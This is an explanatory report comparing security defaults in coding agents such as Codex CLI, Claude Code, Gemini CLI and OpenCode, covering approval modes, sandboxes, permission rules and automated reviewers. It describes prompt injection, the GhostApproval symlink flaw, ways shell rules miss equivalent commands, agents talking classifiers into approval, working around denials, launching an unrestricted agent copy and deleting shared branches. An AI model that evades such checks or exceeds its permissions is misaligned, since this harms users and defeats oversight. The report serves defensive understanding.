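# Security defaults in open-source coding agents, and how incidents have changed them

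## Coding agents and the settings that limit them

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and edit a software project and run commands in it, usually through a text-based command-line interface (CLI) on the developer's own machine. Examples include OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, and independent projects such as OpenCode and Pi. The commands normally run under the developer's own user account, so without further limits an agent can do anything the developer can, including deleting the home directory or uploading login keys to a stranger.

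A security default is the limit that applies to a coding agent when the user has changed no settings. These defaults differ widely. Codex CLI runs commands without internet access and lets them write only inside the project, while Pi runs them immediately with the user's full rights. Defaults also change between releases, sometimes because a researcher reported a vulnerability, a user lost files, or constant approval prompts annoyed people.

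### What happens in one turn

A language model only writes text, so a coding agent also needs a program, which developers call a harness, to act on that text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the steps. The harness sends the model the user's message and the conversation so far. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, replace some lines or run a command. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs it if the rules permit, and sends the output back to the model, which replies again. A turn is the whole series of steps between the user's message and the moment the harness hands control back. In Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, a turn can run for about 100 steps before the harness cuts it off.

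The model cannot touch a file directly, because its reply is, in Joshi's phrase, "a request, not a decision". A security limit therefore has to sit in the harness or the operating system to be of much use, and instructing the model is weaker. When Joshi tried to stop a small model from repeating its closing message, an added instruction did not lower the rate in ten runs per option, but a rule in the harness's display code removed the repetition.

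An agent's loop needs very little code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents. The smallest, a research program called mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines of Python and a single tool. Its main built-in safety controls are caps on steps, cost and time. Codex CLI has about 1.1 million lines. Much of the additional code is for interfaces, extensions and safety, so limiting an agent takes its developers considerable work, and they can choose to leave the limits out.

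### The four settings

The **approval mode** determines which actions need approval and who gives it. When an action needs the user's consent, the harness shows an approval prompt, which the user must answer before the action runs. Barbaste and colleagues describe four modes in Gemini CLI. Plan mode allows only reading, default mode prompts the user for each tool call, auto-edit mode allows file edits without a prompt but still requires one for shell commands, and YOLO mode approves everything.

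A bypass mode is any mode in which an agent's actions run without approval. Products give it names such as YOLO, Full Access and bypassPermissions, and some bypass modes also remove the sandbox. A less drastic option is to save an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt from then on. Another is to use an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one for Codex CLI that is off by default. That reviewer fails closed, meaning that it blocks an action when it cannot reach a decision, such as when the review crashes or times out.

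A **sandbox** is a set of limits that the operating system or a container enforces on the files and network a command can reach. It works even when nobody is paying attention, whereas approval prompts rely on users, who tend to approve nearly everything. OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents the sandbox partly as a remedy for this approval fatigue, because routine commands run inside it without a prompt and users are asked only when a command needs to go beyond its limits.

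The **network access** setting controls whether commands can open connections to other machines. The agent itself still needs to connect to the model, unless the model runs locally, so "network off" refers to the commands the agent starts. Web search can be separate from this setting. By default, Codex CLI's search tool uses a stored index that OpenAI maintains, and it fetches live pages only if the user asks for them or removes the sandbox.

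**Folder trust** is a user's decision to let the agent load and obey a project's configuration files. Those files come from whoever wrote the project, and they can name programs to start or add allow rules. An agent may ask the user to decide when a new folder opens. In headless mode, the agent runs without an interactive user, for example in an automated build, so its maker has to choose the answer in advance.

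### One harmless request

Suppose a developer downloads a JavaScript project, opens it in a coding agent and types "install the dependencies and run the tests". All four settings can apply to this ordinary request.

The harness checks whether the folder is trusted before the model receives any input. If the project contains settings for the agent, the harness must determine whether to load them. Codex CLI may also start as read-only until the user trusts the folder, in which case it cannot install anything without approval.

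The model then reads the file that lists the dependencies and sends a tool call for `npm install`, the usual JavaScript command for installing them. The approval mode determines whether the user sees a prompt before the command runs. Gemini CLI shows one in its default mode, while OpenCode does not by default because it allows nearly everything inside the project. Pi has no built-in approval step, so it runs the command without a prompt.

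Once the command starts, the sandbox limits where it can write. Codex CLI's default allows it to install packages in the project folder, but not to write to the download cache that package managers often keep in the home directory. The default network setting also blocks the download, so the harness prompts the user to exempt this one command. OpenCode and Pi have no sandbox to stop the command.

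The last command, `npm test`, needs no download and stays inside the project. Codex CLI runs it without asking. Its effect is hard to judge from the command alone, because it runs whatever the project's author stored under the name "test". Packages can also include scripts that run during installation. A user who approves the command does not see these scripts. OpenAI notes that package managers and test runners inherit the sandbox's boundaries, so the sandbox also restricts the scripts they run.

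### Two sources of harm

An agent can do damage through the model's own mistakes, even when nobody is attacking it. The model may get a path wrong, treat a folder of unsaved work as clutter, or reset a real database that it mistook for a test one.

The other source is text or files from outside. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or issue (a bug report on a project's site) that the model takes as an instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of a bug report, and a sentence planted in the report makes the model do something else. Hostile project configuration is similar but need not involve the model. The harness reads a settings file and starts a program named in it, regardless of how well the model behaves.

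The four settings do not protect equally against these two sources of harm. An approval prompt can stop harm from either source if the user recognises it, but an attack may be harder to recognise than a mistake. Joshi points out that the model writes the description of its own command, which can make a dangerous action sound safe, and recommends showing the harness's own warning first.

The sandbox blocks both mistaken and malicious deletions outside the writable area. It gives much less protection to files inside the project, and a good share of the model's mistakes will presumably happen there, because that is where it works. Version control, which saves successive states of a project, protects those files better, and OpenAI advises users to commit their work often.

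Network limits mainly defend against steering. An attacker who injects text instructing the model to collect passwords gains little if no command can send them anywhere. The limits help against mistakes only when the mistake would involve a remote system.

Folder trust is the narrowest of the four because it addresses hostile configuration but only partly addresses prompt injection. Gemini CLI applies it to context files, the plain-text project notes that the harness feeds to the model. Pi loads these files whether or not the folder is trusted and, according to its security documentation, cannot prevent injection through them. Even in Gemini CLI, folder trust doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a web page that the model reads later.

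### The agents and their starting points

The table lists each agent's default security settings. The Codex CLI row is based on information from OpenAI, and the other rows are based on the code that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026.

| Agent | Maker | Licence | Starting posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Open source | Sandbox on; writes only in the project; command network off; prompt to go further |
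| Gemini CLI | Google | Open source (Apache-2.0) | Prompt for each tool call; sandbox available |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | Open source | Most actions in the project run without a prompt; no sandbox |
| Pi | earendil-works | Open source | No prompts and no sandbox; trust check on project extensions |
| Aider | Paul Gauthier and community | Open source | Confirmation by the user; no sandbox |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral AI | Open source | Prompt unless a rule or a built-in list of read-only commands applies; no sandbox |
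| OpenHands | OpenHands | Open source | Container or remote workspace available; a configurable policy governs confirmation |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Proprietary | Permission rules and prompts; sandbox off until the user turns it on |

The table omits some details. Codex CLI recommends its writable mode only for folders under version control and read-only mode elsewhere. OpenCode does prompt the user when the model tries to access files outside the project, tries to read `.env` files (which often hold passwords), or appears stuck in a loop.

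Claude Code is not open source, but it belongs in the comparison because it is widely used and Anthropic publishes data on how people use it. Barbaste and colleagues had to work from a copy of its code that circulated in March 2026. The version on sale in July was 2.1.206, and its behaviour may differ from that of the copy.

Codex CLI has kept its name and its rapid release schedule. *Codex CLI Guide 2026* (2026) gives v0.172.0, of 24 November 2026, as the current stable version. Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025 but cut off individual users on its free and consumer plans on 18 June 2026, according to its *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. The replacement, Antigravity CLI, is proprietary, which FOSS Force (2026) reported under the heading of a bait and switch. Business customers kept Gemini CLI, which still receives releases, and Google's *Latest stable release* (2026) lists v0.64.0,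 of 13 October. Any safer defaults in that version do not help the users Google moved to Antigravity CLI.

OpenCode, Pi, Mistral Vibe and OpenHands all had current releases under their own names in July 2026. Aider was by then maintained by its community. Its last stable release was in February, and larger changes were being made in a fork called aider-ce. An older program called opencode, written in Go, continues under the name Crush, so an early report about "opencode" may concern that program instead.

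### How changes leave a record

A security advisory is a public notice about a vulnerability. It normally names the affected versions, the possible effect and the version that contains the fix. Maintainers often publish advisories on the same site as their code.

Many advisories carry a CVE number, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international catalogue that began in 1999. The number consists of "CVE", the year and a serial number, and it lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Severity is scored separately, usually from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score reflects factors such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to do something first, and how much the attacker could read, alter or disable. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. A flaw with a critical score may never have hurt anyone,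 because the score describes what an attacker could do.

The CVE system is much better suited to recording attacks than mistakes by the model. If hostile configuration can start a program without consent, the flaw can be given a CVE number and fixed in a new version. If a model deletes the wrong folder after the user has allowed it to run commands, there may be no vulnerability in the usual sense, and the user is more likely to report the loss in a bug report or an angry post. Counting CVEs would therefore undercount incidents that involve no attacker.

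Open code makes changes to these settings easier to trace, because each change has a date, an author and often a discussion. Codex CLI's "untrusted" approval policy, for example, prompted before commands that could change anything. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) traces its removal to code change 39630 in v0.149.0, dated 20 August 2026. Gemini CLI's notes for v0.64.0 likewise list a numbered fix to how folder trust carries over into headless mode.

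Release notes can miss a change when it ships. Codex CLI v0.169.1 switched the default model on 17 November 2026, but its notes listed no highlights, and the change first appeared three days later in the notes for v0.171.0. *Codex CLI Guide 2026* could date the switch correctly by comparing the files themselves. A security default could also change without appearing in that version's notes. In a closed product such as Claude Code, outsiders would have to notice such a change from the program's behaviour or wait for the vendor to announce it.

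## Approval prompts and what users do with them

### How a harness decides whether to prompt

A harness prompts the user when its rules leave an action undecided. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and usually a pattern. For example, `Bash(git push *)` covers every shell command that begins with `git push`, which uploads a project's history to another machine. A deny rule blocks whatever matches it, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run without one. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is narrower. If a company denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a developer cannot make an exception by allowing the harmless `Bash(aws s3 ls)`.

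A deny rule that names a tool without a pattern is even stricter. The harness omits the tool from what it sends to the model, so the model never tries to use it.

If no rule matches, the approval mode determines what happens. Claude Code's original mode, which Anthropic now calls Manual, prompts for most edits and commands, but not for a built-in list of read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep`. It prompts for any command that it cannot parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

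Coding agents differ in how they resolve conflicting rules. If a developer allows `git *` but wants a prompt before `git push *`, Claude Code prompts before a push regardless of which rule comes first. So does Codex CLI, which applies the most restrictive matching rule, as *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) explains. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so a developer who puts `git *` after `git push *` gets no prompt before a push.

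Codex CLI can catch some badly written rules. A rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex checks the rule against them when it loads the file.

Shell commands are hard to match against permission rules because one line can contain several commands. A rule allowing `npm test` would be dangerous if it also allowed a deletion command added after it. Claude Code therefore splits the line at its operators and checks each part. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it. Claude Code also ignores certain wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` still covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same tests with a 30-second limit.

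Even with careful parsing, a rule can miss a command because it compares text, and several commands can perform the same action. A deny rule for `git push *` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Codex CLI had a similar gap and approved `git -C` commands automatically until v0.128.0. Anthropic warns that a shell rule is not a security boundary around a program and directs users to the sandbox when a restriction must be enforced.

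### What "always allow" saves

Most approval prompts include an option to skip similar prompts in the future. For example, when Claude Code prompts for approval to run `npm test`, the user can choose not to be asked again about `npm test *`, which covers the same command with any further arguments. This saves an allow rule to a settings file in the repository, and the rule applies to every later session there. But permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

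Users can easily save an approval rule that allows more than they intended, and Anthropic has added several checks against this. Claude Code offers the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. If the user approves a line with several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. A rule for `find *` does not cover forms of the `find` search command that delete files or run other programs.

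When a user permanently approves a command, OpenCode saves a pattern that also covers similar commands. It parses each command with tree-sitter, a library that turns code into a syntax tree, then uses a table to look up how many words identify the command. A language model wrote the table, which has about 130 entries and gives `git` two words and `npm run` three. If the user approves `git commit -m "fix typo"`, OpenCode therefore saves `git commit *`. The exact command would be too narrow to match later commits with different messages, and `git *` would also cover pushes. OpenCode also checks the parsed command for file paths and prompts the user if any are outside the project.

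The same choice has a larger effect in Codex CLI than in OpenCode. OpenCode has no sandbox, so a saved rule only removes a prompt. In Codex CLI, an allow rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox, without the file and network limits that would otherwise apply. Codex CLI saves the rule in the user's own configuration instead of the project's.

### Three places to draw the line

Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve most edits, commands and network requests. In August 2026, Anthropic began moving users from this default to an automated reviewer. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists v2.1.283 as the first release in which interactive terminal sessions on every plan start with the reviewer. Manual mode remains available.

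Codex CLI prompts only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox. OpenCode allows everything inside the project, with a few exceptions. The table compares how the three agents treat some common actions when the user has added no rules.

| Action | Claude Code (Manual) | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Run the project's tests | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
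| Install a package from the internet | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| Edit a file outside the project | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Read a `.env` file in the project | No prompt | No prompt | Prompt |

OpenCode is the most permissive of the three agents, yet it is the only one that prompts before reading a file likely to contain passwords (last row). The prompt matters more in OpenCode than it would in Codex CLI, because OpenCode has no network limit to stop a later command from sending the passwords elsewhere.

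OpenAI's arrangement removes most prompts but keeps the limits behind them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in the default mode. The ratio depends on the task and the configuration, but an interruption for about one in 14 actions is still a lot for someone who wants to leave the agent working overnight.

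OpenCode removes prompts but has no sandbox to replace them. It also has no list of dangerous commands and no risk classifier. It saves a snapshot of the project at each step, so users can undo bad edits but not changes that commands make outside the project.

The code that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 also contained a second permission engine, which denies anything no rule allows and keeps the user's approvals in a database. OpenCode's developers have evidently built a stricter alternative, but it does not help users whose sessions still run on the permissive engine.

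Aider and Mistral Vibe also rely on the user's confirmation and are closer to Claude Code's original default. Aider does not assess risk automatically. In Mistral Vibe, each tool can be set to "always", "ask" or "never". Its file-writing tool asks for confirmation before writing to `.env` files, whichever profile the user has chosen. Mistral has also made "always allow" choices persist between sessions.

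### How Codex CLI's modes changed

OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025 with a single setting, `--approval-mode`, whose values, from most to least cautious, were suggest, auto-edit and full-auto. An early README preserved on GitHub has an example that uses full-auto to create "the fanciest todo-list app" and states that Codex will run the result in a sandbox, so even full-auto still had limits. Another copy of the README on GitHub uses auto-edit for a headless run.

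A later README, also preserved on GitHub, describes two settings in place of one, an approval policy and a sandbox policy. By default, the sandbox was read-only and the approval policy was "untrusted", which prompted for every command not on a list of trusted ones.

In September 2025, OpenAI reduced Codex's approval choices to three levels (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). Read-only required explicit approvals. Auto gave the agent full access to the workspace and prompted the user for anything outside it. Full access let the agent read files anywhere and run commands with network access. The announcement presents the change as a simplification, part of a redesign that drew on community feedback, and mentions no security incident.

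OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* shows that `--full-auto` had become redundant by March 2026. The flag was shorthand for a sandbox with a writable workspace and the "on-request" approval policy, which prompts when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox. Users got the same combination without any flag. OpenAI deprecated `--full-auto` in v0.128.0 and pointed users to explicit permission profiles. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.3* (2026) lists its removal from `codex exec`, the headless command, on 31 July 2026. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) dates the stable release to 7 August. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* incorrectly puts the removal in v0.152.0.

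Scripts that still contain the flag now fail. Removing it added no restrictions, though, because users can still choose the same sandbox and approval policy by name.

#### Why retiring "untrusted" removed prompts

OpenAI retired Codex's "untrusted" policy later in August 2026, and this did change what users see. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* counts the change among the most significant steps in hardening Codex's permissions since OpenAI rewrote the program in Rust. But users who follow the recommended migration from "untrusted" to "on-request" will get fewer prompts.

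A developer might let Codex CLI write in the project but want to see each command that could change something. Under the old "untrusted" approval policy, a command to delete an old test file produced a prompt. Under "on-request", the same command runs without one, because the file is in the project and the sandbox permits the deletion. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026) lists "on-request" and "never" as the only values left for the command-line flag. A configuration file can also switch whole categories of prompt on or off, but none of the categories reproduces the old policy.

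The case for calling it hardening rests on other parts of the same code change. OpenAI removed the built-in list of known-safe commands, and Codex CLI now prompts for every command in projects the user has marked as untrusted, unless an explicit rule allows it. This "untrusted" label applies to a folder and is separate from the approval policy of the same name. Users therefore see more prompts in folders they distrust, but those who had wanted to check commands everywhere see fewer. Codex CLI also will not start if it finds the old policy in the configuration, which is safer than silently substituting a weaker one.

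Users can recover some of the lost prompts by writing rules, such as one that prompts before every `git push`. But they have to think of each risky command in advance, whereas the old policy prompted for everything except commands known to be safe. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* adds that OpenAI's page describes these rules as governing commands that run outside the sandbox, so it is unclear how well they work inside it. Users who had combined "untrusted" with full access lost the most, because "on-request" has little reason to prompt when there is no sandbox to go beyond.

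The release notes list only the title of the change, without a reason. It looks like a decision to rely more on the sandbox and less on the user, and no available evidence connects it to a vulnerability.

### How people answer prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on users' behaviour. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the model presents for its work.

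Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That is plausible, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of commands. Plans also give users more to object to, because a safe plan may not be what they wanted. Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence of inattention, because most of its 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command planted among the prompts.

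As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node. Interpreters run whatever code they receive, so a rule that allows every `python` command allows nearly everything, including deleting files and starting other programs.

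It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a hand-made rule. In the first case, almost everyone who writes rules has written one that defeats the purpose of prompting; in the second, about half have.

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips approval prompts. That figure counts sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" can be sensible, for example when the command runs a test suite that the user needs many times a day.

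These figures warrant some caution, particularly Anthropic's interpretation of the approval rate. They all describe Anthropic's own customers, and Anthropic published them to justify replacing prompts with an automated reviewer. It gives no sample size for the 97% or the 39%.

OpenAI has found a similar pattern among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that "a sizable minority" of Codex users inside the company allowed all commands beginning with `python`, but they give no percentage. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex in YOLO mode, so the restricted agent could launch an unrestricted one without approval. People who work at OpenAI presumably know the risks better than most, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Trębacz and colleagues blame the friction of constant prompts, which they say also leads users to switch to full access and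 to approve requests they do not understand.

An allow rule for `python` is riskier in Codex CLI than it looks, because every Python program that matches it runs outside the sandbox. A user may add the rule to get rid of one annoying prompt and thereby lose the protection that made it reasonable to have so few prompts.

Narrow approval rules can take so much work that a user gives up on them. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes writing more than 80 permission patterns for Claude Code and spending a week on their colons, spaces and wildcards. The tool still prompted for command lines that changed directory, fetched the latest git history and displayed part of it. In April the developer replaced all the patterns with one broad allow rule.

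Some of those prompts may have been justified. Git can run programs stored in the folder where it operates, and according to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code prompts when a command changes directory and then runs git, even if each part is read-only. A user who has already allowed both parts probably won't expect another prompt. The extra check protects users who keep their narrow rules, but it may also lead others to abandon such rules.

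### Prompts that named the wrong file

Reading every prompt carefully does not help if the prompt names the wrong file. In July 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed such a flaw, which it called GhostApproval. It involves symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file elsewhere, so a program that writes to the link changes that file. The affected assistants showed the link in the prompt under a name that could look like an ordinary project setting, then wrote to a file outside the project.

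Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that a malicious project could use a symlink with a harmless name to alter sensitive files and, at worst, run its own code on the developer's machine. *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that the models in several assistants had identified the symlink's real destination in their reasoning, but the approval prompt still showed only the harmless name. Windsurf wrote the file before it displayed the prompt, so refusing could only undo a change already made.

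The vendors had responded as follows by late July 2026.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in v1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Cursor | Fixed in v3.0 (CVE-2026-50549, scored 9.8) |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed; CVE number pending |
| Augment | Fix in progress |
| Windsurf | Fix in progress |
| Claude Code | Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability |

In a statement quoted by Forkast, Anthropic argued that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Users must confirm that they trust a directory before they start a session in it, so on this view they are responsible for the consequences of a malicious project. *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary* argues that this would be defensible only if the approval prompt showed the real path. That seems right, because trusting a folder is a general decision, and a prompt for a particular write is of little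 use if it misdescribes the write.

Anthropic changed the software anyway. Forkast reports that v2.1.32 introduced a warning about symbolic links on 5 February 2026. Current versions go further:

- An allow rule applies only if both the link and its destination match it, while a deny rule applies if either does.
- The editing tools refuse to write to a path that is itself a link, and direct the model to the real file.
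- If a folder along the path is a link that leads outside the working directories, any prompt for the write names the real destination.
- When a tool opens a file that the user has approved, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place.

It is unclear whether Wiz's report caused the first of these changes, because the disclosure process also began in February and the dates alone do not show whether it began before the change.

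None of the open-source agents compared here is on Wiz's list, but this proves little because Wiz tested only the six products it named. *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary* credits Codex CLI's sandbox, which checks where a link leads before permitting a write. In May 2026, OpenAI added tests to confirm that Codex's editing tool cannot change a file outside the workspace through a link.

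An earlier disclosure also suggests that Codex CLI was vulnerable. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published a related technique, SymJack, and a report on DEV Community lists Codex CLI and Gemini CLI among the six affected tools. OpenAI merged its new tests around the same time, on 9 May, but it is unclear whether one event led to the other. OpenAI continued to work on the problem in August, when v0.149.0-alpha.4 added an internal mode for opening files without following links, according to Tech Dev Notes.

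A sandbox limits the damage from a misleading approval prompt unless the user approves an exemption from the sandbox. OpenCode, Aider and Mistral Vibe have no sandbox, so if a user approved a prompt that named the wrong file, nothing else in the agent would stop the write.

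## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

In spring 2026, Anthropic released an automated reviewer called auto mode, and OpenAI released one called Auto-review. Both companies pointed to users who had stopped reading approval prompts or had switched them off. An automated reviewer does not get tired after many prompts, but it is a language model judging another language model's actions, so it makes mistakes, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

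### From preview to default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Claude Code's Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) recommended using it in isolated environments because the reviewer might still allow some risky actions. In early June, Anthropic added it as an opt-in on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, cloud services through which companies buy access to Claude. It became generally available on 10 July. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch.

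Enterprise and API customers followed about six weeks later, on 28 September, according to Anthropic's changelog. Since then, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan and provider, unless someone has configured another mode. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

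On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for headless runs on third-party providers or with usage reporting turned off. It reversed the change on 16 October without giving a reason in the changelog. Headless runs now start in Manual mode, where the harness denies any action that needs approval unless there is another way to get it. Anthropic scheduled the last step, making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, for the final week of October, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations.

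OpenAI announced Auto-review on 23 April 2026 as an opt-in feature. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the default setting still sent every request to the user in May. In August, users could turn Auto-review on with a command-line flag new in v0.147.0 (Vaughan, 2026, *When Policies Change Probabilities*). Nothing suggests that OpenAI has changed the default since, but the latest dated evidence is from August.

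### How auto mode decides

Auto mode applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules first, so a narrow allow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` still lets its command run without review. It suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every `python` command, until the user leaves auto mode, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.

The harness then lets through read-only actions and edits to project files, except those on a list of protected paths. The reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes outside the project. Since 23 September, it has also checked read-only and sandboxed shell commands in sessions where it runs on Anthropic's servers.

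The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instructions for the agent and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could use its explanations to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly agreed, and that injected instructions come from tool output. Without the explanations and output, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

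A separate probe scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like prompt injection. An attack succeeds only if it misleads the agent despite any warning and the classifier, which does not read the injected text, accepts the resulting tool call.

Anthropic publishes a long list of actions the classifier blocks by default, including sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying to production, overwriting shared git history, disabling tests that guard security, and starting another agent with its approvals and sandbox off. The classifier allows installing the project's declared dependencies, read-only web requests and most pushes to the current repository. It also allows the agent to read a `.env` file and send the credentials in it to the service they belong to. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and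 gives the classifier the result.

Much of the classifier's job is working out what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies. To authorise a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history a push would overwrite. Permission normally covers one action. Users can't authorise some categories of action by message, including sending data to an untrusted destination, and have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

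Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the harness does not save the instruction as a rule, and the message may be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

After a denial, the agent receives the reason, usually the name of the matching rule, and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, approval prompts return. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. A headless run normally has no approval prompts, so the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work. In the March version, the process ended instead.

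Auto mode mostly fails closed. If the server returns no verdict on an action, the harness denies it. By default, Claude Code asks the user, instead of the classifier, about deletions of critical paths, such as the whole home directory, and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

### How Auto-review decides

Auto-review replaces the person who approves Codex's requests with a second Codex agent, without changing the sandbox or approval policy. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". When the first agent needs something outside the sandbox, such as a network connection, a write to another folder or a visit to a new website, Codex sends the request to the second agent, which returns a decision and a rationale.

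Trębacz and colleagues argue against letting the working agent judge its own requests. An agent optimised to finish a task, they say, is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide on the request. In April, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with its reasoning set to low. In OpenAI's evaluations, stronger models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

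Codex's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's. It receives a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only access, though it rarely does. This reviewer could find out where job "abc123" came from, but it is also exposed to hostile text in tool output. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions. That supports the shorter input for Anthropic's model and instructions, but the result may not hold for OpenAI's.

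The two lists of dangers overlap heavily. Auto-review is meant to block leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions that are hard to reverse. It may approve a nominally risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. OpenAI keeps the reviewer's code and policy in Codex's public repository, and users can substitute their own policy. Claude Code can print its classifier's rules, but Anthropic has moved much of the judging to its own servers, where outsiders can't see the code's history.

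Auto-review denials include an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Anthropic added a similar message in v2.1.281, telling Claude that a denial covered the outcome as well as the exact command. It withdrew the message on 7 October without explanation.

Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. The user can then pick a denied action and approve it for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

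### What never reaches the reviewer

The systems differ most in which actions they submit for review. Codex's reviewer reviews only requests to leave an active sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode reviews tool calls whether or not a sandbox is on, and Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The table compares some common actions for a user who has saved no rules.

| Action | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
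|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Runs without review | Runs without review |
| Run the project's tests | Classifier reviews | Runs in the sandbox without review |
| Delete project files that have no saved copy | Classifier reviews; blocked by default | Runs in the sandbox without review |
| Download the project's declared dependencies | Classifier reviews; allowed by default | Reviewer decides |
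| Write to a file outside the project | Classifier reviews | Reviewer decides |

Codex users are more exposed in the third row's case. A folder of unsaved drafts inside the project is in the sandbox's writable area, so the agent can delete it without any check on whether the user wanted that. In auto mode, a classifier at least makes that check.

Codex does better in the second row. A classifier that does not receive the contents of files the agent has read will have difficulty predicting what a test command will do. Codex runs the tests without review but also without network access, so a hostile test script would have trouble sending anything out. In Claude Code with default settings, a script that the classifier approves runs with the user's full permissions.

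Saved rules also matter more in Codex, because a command that an allow rule lets out of the sandbox makes no approval request and so never reaches the reviewer. OpenAI warns that rules for `python` or `curl` often "erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". Auto mode suspends rules that let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one for `python`. That seems the better design, because many people have such rules.

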